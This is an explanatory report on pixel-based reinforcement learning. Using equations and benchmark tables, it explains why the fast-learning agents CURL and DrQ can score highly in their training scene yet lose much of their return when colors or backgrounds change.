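# Why fast learning and high final return do not guarantee generalization to new visual conditions in pixel-based reinforcement learning

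## What training scores measure and what they leave out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent's environment changes and returns a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, the agent learns to choose actions that bring in more reward in the long run. In pixel-based reinforcement learning, the agent receives only camera images, so it has to work out details such as the robot's joint angles or the ball's position from the pixels. Researchers would like to train robots this way because cameras are cheap and work almost anywhere, and around 2020 they found ways to make simulated robots learn from images far faster than before. However, the same agents often fail when the background, colors or lighting change, even though the task stays the same.

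### From images to actions

Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, describe a typical agent of this kind. Its input is a stack of three consecutive 84-by-84-pixel color images, because a single image doesn't show how fast or in which direction a simulated robot's leg is moving. A neural network called the encoder compresses the stack into a vector of 50 numbers, which two other networks use. The critic estimates an action's future return, or Q-value, and the policy (or actor) picks the action, which for a simulated robot is a setting for each motor.

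Many such agents train these networks with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm described by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018). SAC stores each step of experience (observation, action, reward, next observation) in a replay buffer and reuses it many times, so it doesn't need fresh experience for every update. For each stored step, it computes a target equal to the reward received plus a discounted estimate of the next situation's value. Training moves the critic's estimate toward that target and the policy toward actions to which the critic assigns high values. "Soft" refers to a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of actions, which keeps the agent exploring. In ordinary training, every image in the buffer comes from the scene in which the agent practices.

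Reinforcement learning agents used to perform much worse when they learned from images than when they received the underlying state directly. On a two-legged walking task, Yarats and colleagues report that SAC scored 974 out of 1,000 when given joint positions and velocities, but 33 when given pixels, after the same number of episodes. Closing that gap became the goal of a line of work that includes the two main examples here, the contrastive agent CURL and the augmentation-based agent DrQ.

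### The Control Suite

Those scores come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical tasks that Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) released as a common benchmark in *DeepMind Control Suite*. In one task the agent swings up a pole on a cart, and in another it makes a planar "cheetah" run. Nearly every task gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The cheetah's reward rises in proportion to its forward speed, up to 10 meters per second. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the total reward for an episode, called the return, lies between 0 and 1,000. According to *dm_control* (2020), the paper on the suite's software, a perfect 1,000 is usually out of reach, but anything below 800 is clearly sub-optimal. The suite is still in use. *V-Simba* (2026) reports results on 18 of its tasks and leaves out the easy ones.

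Tassa and colleagues varied the starting state of each task so that an agent could not simply memorize one sequence of movements. However, they gave the models a common set of colors and textures to keep them visually uniform. An agent trained on the standard images therefore sees many starting positions but only one appearance.

### Separating the world from its picture

The latent state *s* consists of the facts about the world that determine dynamics and reward, such as joint angles and object positions. An action *a* takes the world from *s* to a next state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) and yields reward r(*s*, *a*). The agent receives an image *o*, which a renderer O_ξ(*o* | *s*) produces from the latent state. Here ξ is the visual configuration, meaning the background, colors, lighting and anything else that governs appearance. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues,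 2026) uses this formulation and adds the key condition that neither P nor r depends on ξ. A visual shift is a change in ξ that leaves P and r unchanged. For example, repainting the floor changes neither the angles at which a walker falls over nor the reward for a given stride.

The return of a policy π under the visual configuration ξ is then

J(π; ξ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s₉₉₉, a₉₉₉) ],

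where E is the average over starting states and over any randomness in the renderer, the policy and the dynamics. (Cherepanov and colleagues give later rewards a little less weight; with the Control Suite's fixed-length episodes the plain sum is usual.) The policy acts on stacks of images from O_ξ, and since ξ appears in neither P nor r, a new ξ can change the return only by changing the actions that the agent takes. The training return is J(π; train), and the generalization gap is

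Δ(π) = J(π; train) − J(π; eval),

with the same fixed policy in both terms and a visual configuration in the second that the agent did not train on. An agent that earns 900 in its own scene and 300 against a new background has a gap of 600.

The gap between training and test return is a poor measure of generalization on its own. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a random policy gets almost no reward in either environment, so its gap is near zero. They advise researchers to look first at test return and use the gap as a supplement. Some of the small gaps in Cherepanov and colleagues' results came from agents that failed in both training and testing.

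The definition also allows visual changes under which no policy could do well. A renderer could paint the walker exactly the color of the wall behind it, or turn the whole image black, without changing the dynamics P or the reward r. A large gap is therefore evidence about what the agent learned only if the new images still show what the task requires.

### Two numbers from one curve

Papers on pixel-based agents mostly report learning curves. Yarats and colleagues, for example, pause training every 10,000 environment steps, run ten episodes with the current policy, and plot the average return. They repeat the training run with ten random seeds. The curve shows both sample efficiency, which is how few environment steps the agent needs to reach a given training return, and asymptotic return, which is the training return at which the curve levels off.

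Researchers often read the training curve at two fixed points. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020), which introduced the agent of that name, uses 100,000 steps to measure the speed of early learning and 500,000 steps because agents with direct access to the state have leveled off on many tasks by then. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020), which introduced DrQ, uses the same checkpoints and labels them the data-efficient and asymptotic regimes. The second label is a convention, since an agent working from images may still be improving at 500,000 steps even if one with access to joint angles has stopped. The steps also count simulator ticks rather than decisions, so an agent that holds each action for four ticks makes only 25,000 decisions in 100,000 steps. Those steps amount to only a hundred episodes, however long the agent holds each action.

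Learning speed and final return both depend only on the training return J(π_k; train), where π_k is the agent's policy after *k* steps. Neither depends on the policy's return under any other visual appearance. In a hypothetical example, agents A and B train in the same scene, and at each checkpoint someone also runs both policies, without further learning, in front of a new background.

| Environment steps | Training return, A | Training return, B | New background, A | New background, B |
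|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 600 | 600 | 560 | 240 |
| 300,000 | 850 | 850 | 800 | 210 |
| 500,000 | 900 | 900 | 850 | 200 |

A and B need the same number of steps to reach 600, and if both curves level off at 900, their asymptotic returns are also equal. But at the last checkpoint, A has a gap of 50 and B has a gap of 700. A reader who saw only the two training columns would have no reason to choose A over B for a room with different wallpaper.

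Real agents come close to this pattern. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, trained agents in one fixed scene and periodically tested them in scenes with random colors. They compared SAC with their own method, SODA, which also trains the encoder to produce similar features for an image and a heavily altered copy of it. SODA learned about as fast as SAC in the training scene and converged to a similar level, but its return was much higher in the recolored scenes. The curves are averages over five runs and the match in training is approximate, but the training curves alone would not have shown most of the difference between the two methods.

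The researchers who developed the fast learners knew that training scores leave out generalization. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with the CURL paper, says that the Control Suite tests an agent in the environment where it trained and is therefore "not applicable for studying generalization". It uses Procgen, a collection of video games with separate training and test levels, for that purpose. Scores under new visual conditions are not hard to obtain in simulation. Hansen and Wang obtained them by running each policy a second time under another renderer.

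### Which changes count

Generalization covers more than changes in appearance. Kirk and colleagues classify these changes using a variable called the context, which stays fixed during an episode and may affect the images, the dynamics, the reward or the starting state. Their example of a self-driving car combines several of these. Weather and time of day change what the camera records, a different road surface changes how the car responds to the brakes, and a new destination changes what counts as success. Only weather and time of day are visual shifts, and rain also changes the dynamics if it reduces the tires' grip. Procgen's test levels differ from the training levels in both layout and appearance, so a drop in score there does not isolate the effect of appearance.

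In a zero-shot test, the agent gets no data from the test environment beforehand and does no further learning. Two experiments by Yarats and colleagues can easily be mistaken for tests of this kind. In the first, they replaced the static background with colored balls that bounced around the frame, and trained agents on those images. This tests whether an agent can learn despite clutter, but not how it performs when clutter first appears after training. In the second, they used the encoder from an agent that had learned to walk to initialize new agents, which were then trained to stand or run. The images looked the same in all three tasks but the reward differed, and the new agents continued to learn. Both experiments are informative about encoders, but neither measures Δ(π) for a fixed policy under a visual shift.

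### Preferences that the data do not supply

If A and B earn the same training return at every checkpoint, that return can't explain the difference between them. Part of the explanation may be inductive bias, which is anything other than the training data that makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) gives convolution as a standard example. A fully connected unit that reads an 84-by-84 grayscale image has a separate weight for each of the 7,056 pixels, so what it learns about an edge in the top left corner doesn't help it detect one at the bottom right. A convolutional layer slides one small filter, say three pixels by three with nine weights, across the whole image, so a filter that detects an edge in one place detects it everywhere. This property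 is built into the network by an engineer rather than learned from data, and it helps because real images tend to have similar local structure all over.

Convolution's bias is specific to position, so it gives the network no reason to treat a red floor and a blue floor alike. Besides architecture, Battaglia and colleagues count penalties on large weights, the optimization algorithm and data augmentation as sources of bias, and they warn that a badly matched bias can rule out good solutions.

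A learner cannot generalize without some bias, meaning a prior preference among functions. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) draws this from the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that no learning algorithm is best across all possible problems. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) make a similar point about agents in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, writing that good performance in unseen environments is generally unfeasible without further assumptions about how those environments are structured. These assumptions need not be new ones, since an agent with a convolutional encoder and randomly cropped training images already has several.

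### The strength of the claim

One pair of agents like A and B is enough to show that fast learning and a high final return do not *guarantee* generalization to new visual conditions. Two stronger claims are often made alongside this one, and they require separate evidence.

It is implausible that training return is unrelated to return under a visual shift, since an agent that cannot walk in its training scene is unlikely to walk in a new one. The generalization gap Δ(π) is the difference between the two returns, so J(π; eval) = J(π; train) − Δ(π), and any improvement in training return carries over in full if the gap stays constant. Kirk and colleagues observe that ordinary reinforcement learning research implicitly relies on this assumption.

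The other stronger claim is that progress in training works against generalization. This would require the gap to grow by more than the training return does, so that the agent gets worse under the new appearance while it improves under the old one. B's numbers in the table follow this pattern, but B is invented, and finding out whether real agents do the same requires measurement. This report examines the weaker claim that fast learning and high final return do not guarantee generalization, and evidence for it is not by itself evidence for either of the stronger claims.

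## How CURL and DrQ learn quickly from images

An agent that learns from images has to train its encoder and its policy at the same time, using the experience it has collected so far. CURL and DrQ, both published in April 2020, made this much faster. CURL gives the encoder a second training objective that doesn't depend on reward. DrQ keeps SAC's objective but shifts the training images by a few pixels and averages the critic's estimates over several shifted copies.

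### The encoder's weak training signal

In a SAC agent that learns from pixels, the encoder usually learns only from the critic's error, which is a single number for each stored step. Backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, must use that number to adjust weights throughout an encoder whose input is 63,504 pixel values (three 84-by-84 images with three color channels each). Early in training, the error carries little information about the task because the reward in the target is often close to zero and the critic's estimate of future return is close to random.

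Experience is also scarce and repetitive. Kostrikov and colleagues say agents usually train on 10,000 to 100,000 steps from a few hundred episodes, and neighboring images in an episode look almost alike. They trained SAC with the same policy network but with encoders from five earlier agents, ranging from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Returns got worse as the encoders got larger, and on the walking task none of the five did well. Kostrikov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a network fits the peculiarities of its stored data instead of the underlying pattern. When they shifted the training images by small random amounts, all five encoders reached similar returns, and returns on the walking task were much higher than before.

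This kind of overfitting lowers even the training return, because the agent keeps entering poses it hasn't stored, and a critic that has memorized the stored images gives bad estimates for the new poses. The new poses all appear in front of the same background, so a remedy only has to work in the training scene.

### CURL's matching task

Srinivas and colleagues hypothesized that an agent needs much less data to learn control once its encoder extracts useful features, and that it can learn such features from the images alone. They borrowed contrastive learning from computer vision, where it trains a network to pick out an altered copy of an image from among many others.

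Each update begins with a random minibatch of 512 observations from the replay buffer. Each observation consists of three frames rendered at 100 by 100 pixels. CURL takes two random 84-by-84 crops of each observation, one as the query and the other as the key. Each crop uses the same position in all three frames to preserve the motion between them.

The query encoder turns each query into a vector q of 50 numbers, and a key encoder with the same architecture turns each key into a vector k. CURL scores the similarity of a query and a key as qᵀWk, where W is a 50-by-50 matrix that the agent also learns. For a given query, the key from the same observation is the positive, k₊, and the keys from the other 511 observations are the negatives. The loss for that query is

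L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ) ],

where the sum runs over all 512 keys, including the positive. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, but the paper's code minimizes this version.) The fraction is the probability that the agent assigns to the correct key. If all keys score the same, that probability is 1/512 and the loss is log 512, or about 6.2. The loss approaches zero as the positive's score rises above all the others.

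Gradient descent on this loss changes the query encoder and W. The key encoder receives no gradient and instead follows the query encoder at a distance. After each update its weights become

θ_key ← 0.95 θ_key + 0.05 θ_query,

so the keys change more slowly than the queries that have to match them. On the cheetah task, Srinivas and colleagues found that this worked better than using the query encoder for both jobs. The score qᵀWk also worked better than the cosine similarity common in computer vision. In another test they applied the contrastive loss to single frames instead of stacks. Returns fell on most tasks, especially those that depend on balance or coordination, which suggests that the matching task also helps the encoder pick up movement.

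The query crops also go through SAC's ordinary update. The contrastive loss and SAC's loss have equal weight, and both adjust the query encoder. The policy acts on the query encoder's features, so the agent doesn't need W or the key encoder after training.

CURL therefore adds the contrastive loss to SAC and also trains SAC's own networks on randomly cropped images. Comparing CURL with plain SAC can't separate the effects of these two changes, but later experiments suggest that the crops matter more.

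### DrQ's shifted copies

DrQ trains on the reinforcement learning objective alone. Whenever the agent takes an image from the replay buffer, it adds a 4-pixel border on each side by repeating the edge pixels, then cuts a random 84-by-84 window out of the result. This shifts the picture by at most 4 pixels horizontally and 4 vertically. The agent draws a new shift each time it reuses an image, but it does not shift images while acting.

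The justification is that a small shift doesn't change how good an action is. If T(o, ν) is the observation o shifted by an amount ν, then

Q(o, a) = Q(T(o, ν), a)

for every observation, action and permitted shift. Not every image transformation has this property. Flipping a photograph of a cat still gives a photograph of a cat, but flipping an image of the cheetah makes it appear to run the other way, and the reward depends on the direction.

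DrQ uses this equality in both halves of the critic's update. For a stored step i with reward rᵢ and next observation o′ᵢ, it makes K shifted copies of o′ᵢ and averages over them to get the target:

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q′(T(o′ᵢ, ν′ᵢₖ), a′ᵢₖ).

Here γ is the discount factor, Q′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and a′ᵢₖ is the action that the policy picks for the k-th copy. (SAC's entropy bonus also enters the target, but the formula leaves it out for simplicity.) DrQ then makes M shifted copies of the current observation oᵢ and trains the critic to give the same target for each of them. Over a minibatch of N steps the loss is

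(1/NM) Σᵢ Σₘ [ Q(T(oᵢ, νᵢₘ), aᵢ) − yᵢ ]².

Kostrikov and colleagues set K and M to 2 on the Control Suite. Suppose the reward is 0.5, γ is 0.99, and the critic's copy values two shifts of the next observation at 40 and 44. The average is 42, so the target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 42 = 42.08. If the critic values two shifts of the present observation at 39 and 45, the update moves both values toward 42.08. Averaging over K shifts makes the target less noisy, and using the same target for all M shifts trains the critic to give them similar values.

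### RAD and DrQ-v2

At the same time, Laskin and colleagues developed an even simpler agent, RAD (reinforcement learning with augmented data). It applies one random alteration to each training image and otherwise leaves SAC unchanged. When K = M = 1, DrQ is the same as RAD except for the choice of alteration and some settings.

Laskin and colleagues compared six image alterations on the walking task, alone and in pairs, including conversion to grayscale and random rotation. Most helped, but random cropping alone beat everything else by a large margin. A crop both hides the edges of the image and moves what remains, so they tested those effects separately and found that the gain came from moving the image, while hiding the edges did little. On some tasks, placing the image at random inside a frame only two pixels taller and wider was enough.

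Crops and shifts of this size are called weak augmentation. They change the training images slightly, and they mainly speed up learning.

*Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) introduced DrQ's successor, DrQ-v2, which keeps the random shifts and changes much of the rest. It smooths each shifted image by averaging neighboring pixels and uses one shifted copy where DrQ used two. It replaces SAC with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), whose policy outputs a single action. The agent adds random noise to this action to explore, and the noise shrinks during training. DrQ-v2 also adds up three steps of real reward before using the critic's estimate, and its replay buffer holds ten times as many steps as DrQ's. With these changes, it learned from pixels to make a simulated humanoid walk, which no earlier agent had done without learning a model of its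 environment. Training took about 30 million environment steps, or 86 hours on one graphics processor.

### The gains in training return

The table gives each agent's average training return on the six tasks that the 2020 papers share, after 100,000 and 500,000 environment steps. The CURL and DrQ scores come from the papers that introduced them, and the remaining columns come from Laskin and colleagues. The "SAC, state" agent receives joint positions and velocities instead of images.

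| Task | SAC, pixels | CURL | RAD | DrQ | SAC, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 224 / 192 | 767 / 926 | 856 / 947 | 901 / 938 | 811 / 923 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 200 / 419 | 582 / 841 | 828 / 863 | 759 / 868 | 835 / 848 |
| Reacher, easy | 136 / 145 | 538 / 929 | 826 / 955 | 601 / 942 | 746 / 923 |
| Cheetah, run | 130 / 197 | 299 / 518 | 447 / 728 | 344 / 660 | 616 / 795 |
| Walker, walk | 127 / 42 | 403 / 902 | 504 / 918 | 612 / 921 | 891 / 948 |
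| Ball in cup, catch | 97 / 312 | 769 / 959 | 840 / 974 | 913 / 963 | 746 / 974 |
| Mean of the six | 152 / 218 | 560 / 846 | 717 / 898 | 688 / 882 | 774 / 902 |

All three new agents did far better at 100,000 steps than plain SAC did at 500,000. By 500,000 steps they had nearly caught up with the state-based agent, except on the cheetah task. The ranking among the three is less certain. On the reacher task at 100,000 steps, for example, RAD's 826 and DrQ's 601 both have standard deviations above 200. The baselines also vary between papers. Kostrikov and colleagues list 228 for state-based SAC on the cheetah task at 100,000 steps, while the table lists 616, so whether a pixel-based agent appears to learn as fast as a state-based one depends partly on the choice of baseline.

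*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) avoids some of these problems by comparing the methods within one code base, on the same six tasks for 500,000 steps. SAC averaged 265 without augmentation, 836 with RAD's single random crop and 808 with DrQ's averaging over two crops. With QT-Opt, which searches for the action with the highest Q-value instead of training a policy network, the averages were 372, 820 and 801. The gain is therefore not specific to SAC, and DrQ's extra averaging did not improve on a single crop in these runs.

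In 2021, Yarats and colleagues described nine of the 24 tasks in their DrQ-v2 experiments as largely saturated and advised researchers to stop using them for comparisons. Agents that also learn to predict what follows from their actions now get the highest scores. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) compares several of these agents with DrQ-v2 on twelve of the harder tasks after a million steps. On the task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, DrQ-v2 scored 168, the model-based agent TD-MPC2 scored 197, and the paper's own agent, DR.Q (not to be confused with DrQ), scored 324. On the task of making a simulated dog stand, the new agent scored 700 and DrQ-v2 scored 43. These scores are training returns, like those from 2020.

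### Why a few pixels matter so much

Random shifts seem to matter mainly in the early stages of learning. Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, trained DrQ-v2 on the cheetah task and turned the shifts off after 500,000 steps. The return didn't drop, and if anything it rose slightly. An agent that never had the shifts failed to make consistent progress. Laskin and colleagues give translation invariance, the ability to recognize a robot wherever it appears in the picture, as the main intuition behind cropping. However, Cetin, Ball and colleagues point out that the Control Suite's cameras stay fixed relative to the robot, so this ability should be of little use there.

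To recreate that early stage under controlled conditions, Cetin and colleagues collected 15,000 steps on the cheetah task with a random policy, trained a critic and its encoder on this fixed data, and then trained a policy to maximize the critic's estimates. When they shifted the images during the critic's training, the resulting policy achieved a return of 86.5, although the best episode in the data had a return of only 10.8. Without the shifts, the policy's return was 9.2, even though the critic fit its targets more closely, with a final error of 0.0021 compared with 0.021.

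A critic can match its targets closely and still be wrong because each target includes the critic's own estimate for the next observation. When rewards are close to zero, that estimate is nearly the whole target, and at the start of training it is mostly noise from the network's random initial weights. A flexible enough network can reduce its error by reproducing the noise. In the run without shifts, the critic's estimates correlated almost perfectly with its targets but much less with the actual returns. Cetin and colleagues named this "catastrophic self-overfitting".

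Their other runs suggest that the convolutional encoder makes this failure possible. When the critic received joint positions instead of images, the return was 79.1 without augmentation. With a frozen encoder taken from the run with shifts, it was 77.6, and even a frozen encoder with random weights gave 43.6. The failure was worst when the critic's error could change the convolutional encoder and the rewards were small. Scaling the rewards up, or adding up ten steps of real reward before using the critic's estimate, raised the return to between 36 and 39.

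Cetin and colleagues propose an explanation based on the gradients that flow back into the encoder. A convolutional layer produces a map of features, one for each location in the image, and backpropagation assigns each location a correction. Without shifts, these corrections varied sharply between neighboring locations, and the sharp differences stayed in the same places from one update to the next. The encoder's features came to vary just as sharply, and they were 2.85 times as sensitive to small changes in the input as those of the agent trained with shifts. When the image moves by a few pixels each time the agent reuses it, the correction at a given location applies to a slightly different patch each time. Over many updates, the sharp differences tend to cancel, while the smooth parts of the corrections add up.

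If this is right, the smoothing should work without changing the images. To test this, Cetin and colleagues built A-LIX, which replaces each feature with a random weighted average of its neighbors in the map and adjusts the size of the neighborhood based on how jagged the gradients are. They used it in place of DrQ-v2's random shifts. On 15 medium and hard Control Suite tasks, A-LIX learned faster than DrQ-v2 and reached higher final returns.

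This is good evidence that an agent can learn quickly without training on shifted images. It doesn't fully rule out that some tolerance of shifts helps, because mixing neighboring features also blurs position slightly. Most of the detailed diagnosis also comes from the cheetah task. But a method can evidently speed up training greatly by keeping the critic from fitting its own noise, and that mechanism doesn't teach the agent which parts of the image matter for the task.

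### Whether the contrastive loss adds anything

Cetin and colleagues' account also covers CURL. The failure they describe requires an encoder that learns only from the critic's error, and CURL's encoder also learns from a contrastive loss. But CURL crops its images too, and the crops alone may be enough to prevent the failure. RAD, which has no contrastive loss, outscored CURL on all six tasks at both checkpoints. That comparison is only suggestive, because on most of the tasks RAD moved the whole image around inside a larger frame instead of cropping it as CURL did.

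Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) ran a more systematic comparison in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* They added many self-supervised losses to the same SAC agent. Such losses use targets that come from the data itself, as in CURL. Some trained the agent to match pairs of altered images, some to reconstruct the image, and others to predict how far it had been rotated or which action connected two observations. They trained every version for 100,000 steps on the same six tasks, with ten random seeds.

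No version with a self-supervised loss outperformed DrQ overall. In 11 of 19 cases, the added loss did not improve on SAC with plain random crops, and a few losses made the agent perform worse than SAC with no augmentation. Li and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search for the best weighted combination of losses, but the best one they found performed only slightly better than RAD and worse than DrQ. On a target-reaching task with a real robot arm, SAC with random crops outperformed CURL, and the agent without augmentation failed to learn an effective policy.

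The pattern did not hold on seven Atari games, where augmentation did not help overall and the best agent was one that learned to reconstruct its input. Li and colleagues also applied the self-supervised losses only alongside reinforcement learning in the comparisons above, so the results do not cover encoders trained on images before reinforcement learning begins. For the Control Suite, though, weak augmentation seems to account for most of CURL's speed. The experiments all measured return in the training environment, so they do not show whether a self-supervised loss that adds nothing there would help under a visual shift.

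### What the two objectives require

CURL and DrQ both train the agent to treat certain pairs of images alike. This encourages the agent to be invariant to a narrow range of changes, meaning that its output stays the same despite them.

DrQ's loss penalizes the critic when

Q(T(o, ν), a) ≠ Q(T(o, ν′), a),

for two shifts ν and ν′ of at most 4 pixels in each direction. The penalty applies to the Q-value and not to the features, so the encoder may produce different vectors for the two copies if the critic maps both to the same number. CURL's loss applies to the features. It requires that two crops of one observation, whose positions can differ by about 15 pixels in each direction, score higher with each other than with crops of other observations. That is a relative requirement, and the two feature vectors don't have to be equal.

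Robustness to a visual shift would require something else. Let o_ξ(s) be the image of latent state s under the visual configuration ξ. The critic would have to satisfy

Q(o_ξ(s), a) = Q(o_ξ′(s), a)

for a training configuration ξ and a new configuration ξ′ with, say, a different floor color. Moving an image a few pixels to the left never turns ξ into ξ′. A blue floor is still blue after the move, the light still falls from the same side, and the background moves along with the robot. Since the replay buffer holds images from only one configuration, neither method ever compares two images of one latent state that differ in color, background or lighting. The value of each loss depends only on what the networks output for training images and their shifted copies. If two encoders agree on all of those images, they have exactly the same loss, however much they disagree about a red floor.

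An encoder may still tolerate some of these changes for reasons unrelated to the augmentation. Stone and colleagues found that agents trained on the standard images coped much better with new colors than with new backgrounds, but training with small shifts doesn't directly teach an agent to tolerate a new color.

How researchers chose the augmentation also matters. Laskin and colleagues preferred cropping on the Control Suite because it gave the highest training return, and Kostrikov and colleagues chose random shifts for simplicity and performance after comparing several transformations. When colors never change, teaching the agent to ignore them does little to improve performance. But when Laskin and colleagues tested agents on a video game with unseen visual themes, altering colors helped more than cropping.

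### CURL's loss with one background and with many

CURL has a second objective for learning good features. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) describes this objective as pulling augmented versions of one observation together and pushing augmented versions of different observations apart. Its effect on how CURL represents the background depends on whether the background varies during training, so it may not make CURL better than DrQ at handling new backgrounds.

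Suppose, as a simplification, that some of the encoder's features describe the robot's pose and the others describe the background, and that W compares the two groups separately. The score of query i with key j is then a sum of two parts,

qᵢᵀWkⱼ = A(poseᵢ, poseⱼ) + B.

With a single fixed background, B has the same value c for every pair of images in the minibatch. Writing Aᵢⱼ for the pose part, the probability of the correct key becomes

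exp(Aᵢᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(Aᵢⱼ + c) = exp(Aᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Aᵢⱼ),

because the factor exp(c) appears in every term and cancels. The background can't help the agent tell one observation from another, so its contribution to the score drops out of the loss. (The crops do show slightly different parts of the background, but the agent chooses the two crop positions independently, so this doesn't help to match a query with its key.) One encoder might give the same background features for any wall, and another might give wildly different ones for every wall except the one in the training scene. Their contrastive losses would be identical. The loss therefore places no constraint on how the encoder responds to a new background.

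Stone and colleagues note that the camera view, lighting and background are constant in the standard Control Suite, so every change in the image reflects a change in some variable that matters for the task. On tasks such as cheetah and walker, the camera follows the robot, so any pattern on the floor moves through the picture. The pattern can then help distinguish observations, and minimizing the loss may lead the encoder to represent it even though it is arbitrary.

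Now suppose each training episode has its own background. The two crops of an observation share a background, while most other observations in the minibatch come from different episodes and have different backgrounds. B is then higher for the correct key than for most of the wrong keys, so features that describe the background help to find the match.

An encoder could greatly reduce CURL's contrastive loss by identifying only the background. After 100,000 environment steps, the replay buffer holds about 100 episodes, so a minibatch of 512 contains around five other observations from the same episode as the query. If each episode has its own background, an encoder that identified it perfectly and ignored the robot could narrow the match to about six candidates. Its loss would be roughly log 6, or 1.8, compared with 6.2 for random guessing. If the background is a video that changes from frame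 to frame, the encoder could also distinguish observations within an episode, reducing the loss further without any information about the robot.

The contrastive loss can approach zero without any background features if pose features alone can distinguish all 512 observations in the minibatch. But many of these poses are similar, especially in a repetitive movement such as running, and two observations with nearly the same pose can have completely different backgrounds. The loss then pushes their encodings apart, even though the best action is nearly the same in both. SAC's loss also trains the encoder and may counteract this, so we can't determine the net effect on a real agent from the contrastive loss formula alone.

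DrQ's loss doesn't include this incentive. The background affects neither the dynamics nor the reward, so if the policy's behavior is held fixed, the true value of an action in a latent state is the same whatever the background. Background features can still lower DrQ's loss during training, but only by helping the critic fit noise in its targets or by acting as proxies for facts about the latent state that happen to correlate with a particular background in the stored data.

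## How far returns fall when colors and backgrounds change

The objectives of CURL and DrQ don't determine how the encoder responds to a new scene, so researchers have to run the agents in new scenes to measure how much return they lose.

### Repainted scenes and video backgrounds

In *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, Grigsby and Qi (2020) added graphical variety to existing control tasks and found that the methods of the time struggled with it. Stone and colleagues then released the Distracting Control Suite, which varies colors, backgrounds and camera position with adjustable intensity. They trained some agents with these distractions and tested others that had trained without them, and only the second group's results are zero-shot.

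Hansen and colleagues later tested DrQ zero-shot in this suite, and its return fell as they raised the intensity. The suite originally changed the scene at every simulator tick, so an agent that held each action for eight ticks saw much larger jumps between decisions than one that held each action for two. This made the same intensity setting harder on some tasks than on others. Before testing, they reduced the problem by changing the scene every second tick instead.

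The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which Hansen and Wang released with SODA, is simpler and became a standard test. An agent trains for 500,000 steps in one fixed Control Suite scene, then performs the same task without further learning in four sets of new scenes. Two sets, one easy and one hard, randomize the colors of the background, floor and robot. The other two use natural videos, which replace only the sky in the easy set and both the sky and the floor in the hard set.

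The table gives the average return over five training runs. The lower half averages returns across five tasks: making the walker walk, making it stand, swinging up a pole on a cart, catching a ball in a cup, and spinning an object with a robot finger.

| Task | Agent | Training scene | Easy colors | Hard colors | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | CURL | 902 | 645 | 445 | 556 | 58 |
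| Walker, walk | RAD | 883 | 636 | 400 | 606 | 56 |
| Walker, walk | DrQ | 892 | – | 520 | 682 | 104 |
| Mean of five tasks | CURL | – | 705 | 497 | 526 | 72 |
| Mean of five tasks | RAD | – | 744 | 568 | 521 | 106 |
| Mean of five tasks | DrQ | – | – | 603 | 578 | 139 |

The test scores for CURL and RAD come from Hansen and Wang. Hansen and colleagues provided the test scores for DrQ, which used one shifted copy per image, and the training returns for both RAD and DrQ. Srinivas and colleagues reported CURL's training return from their own code, so CURL's gap is approximate. Hansen and colleagues skipped the easy colors because they considered that set solved. Newer methods did well on it, but CURL and RAD lost more than a quarter of their walking return.

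On the walking task, DrQ's generalization gap is 372 with hard colors, 210 with easy videos and 788 with hard videos. RAD's gaps are larger, at 483, 277 and 827. With hard videos, CURL and RAD do about as badly as plain SAC, which never learned to walk and scored 42 in its own training scene after the same number of steps.

The ranking among the three agents is less certain than the size of the drop. With hard colors, the standard deviation across runs is 99 for CURL, 61 for RAD and 91 for DrQ, similar in size to the differences between the agents' average returns. On the ball-catching task, DrQ's average of 365 has a standard deviation of 210. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, chose CURL, DrQ and four other agents for their experiments on this benchmark partly because others can reproduce the published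 results.

Whether returns fall more with new colors or new backgrounds depends on the task. On the walker's walking and standing tasks, all three agents' returns fell more with hard colors than with easy videos. On the cart-and-pole and finger tasks, they fell more with the videos. RAD, for example, scored 590 on the cart-and-pole task with hard colors and 373 with easy videos. Stone and colleagues' finding that new colors are easier than new backgrounds therefore doesn't hold for every task and every strength of change.

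### How much of the drop comes from the agent

A hard video hides the floor, which a walker's controller may need to see, so some of the lost return could come from missing information. Hansen and Wang also noticed that their baseline agents tended to rely on features such as shadows, which may be missing from the test scenes.

Other agents' scores on the same images help separate these explanations. If any agent earns a certain return from a set of images, those images contain enough information to earn it. SVEA, a method by Hansen and colleagues that trains the critic on both ordinary and heavily altered images, scored 760 on the walking task with hard colors, while DrQ, which has the same network architecture, scored 520. At least 240 points of DrQ's 372-point gap therefore can't be due to missing information.

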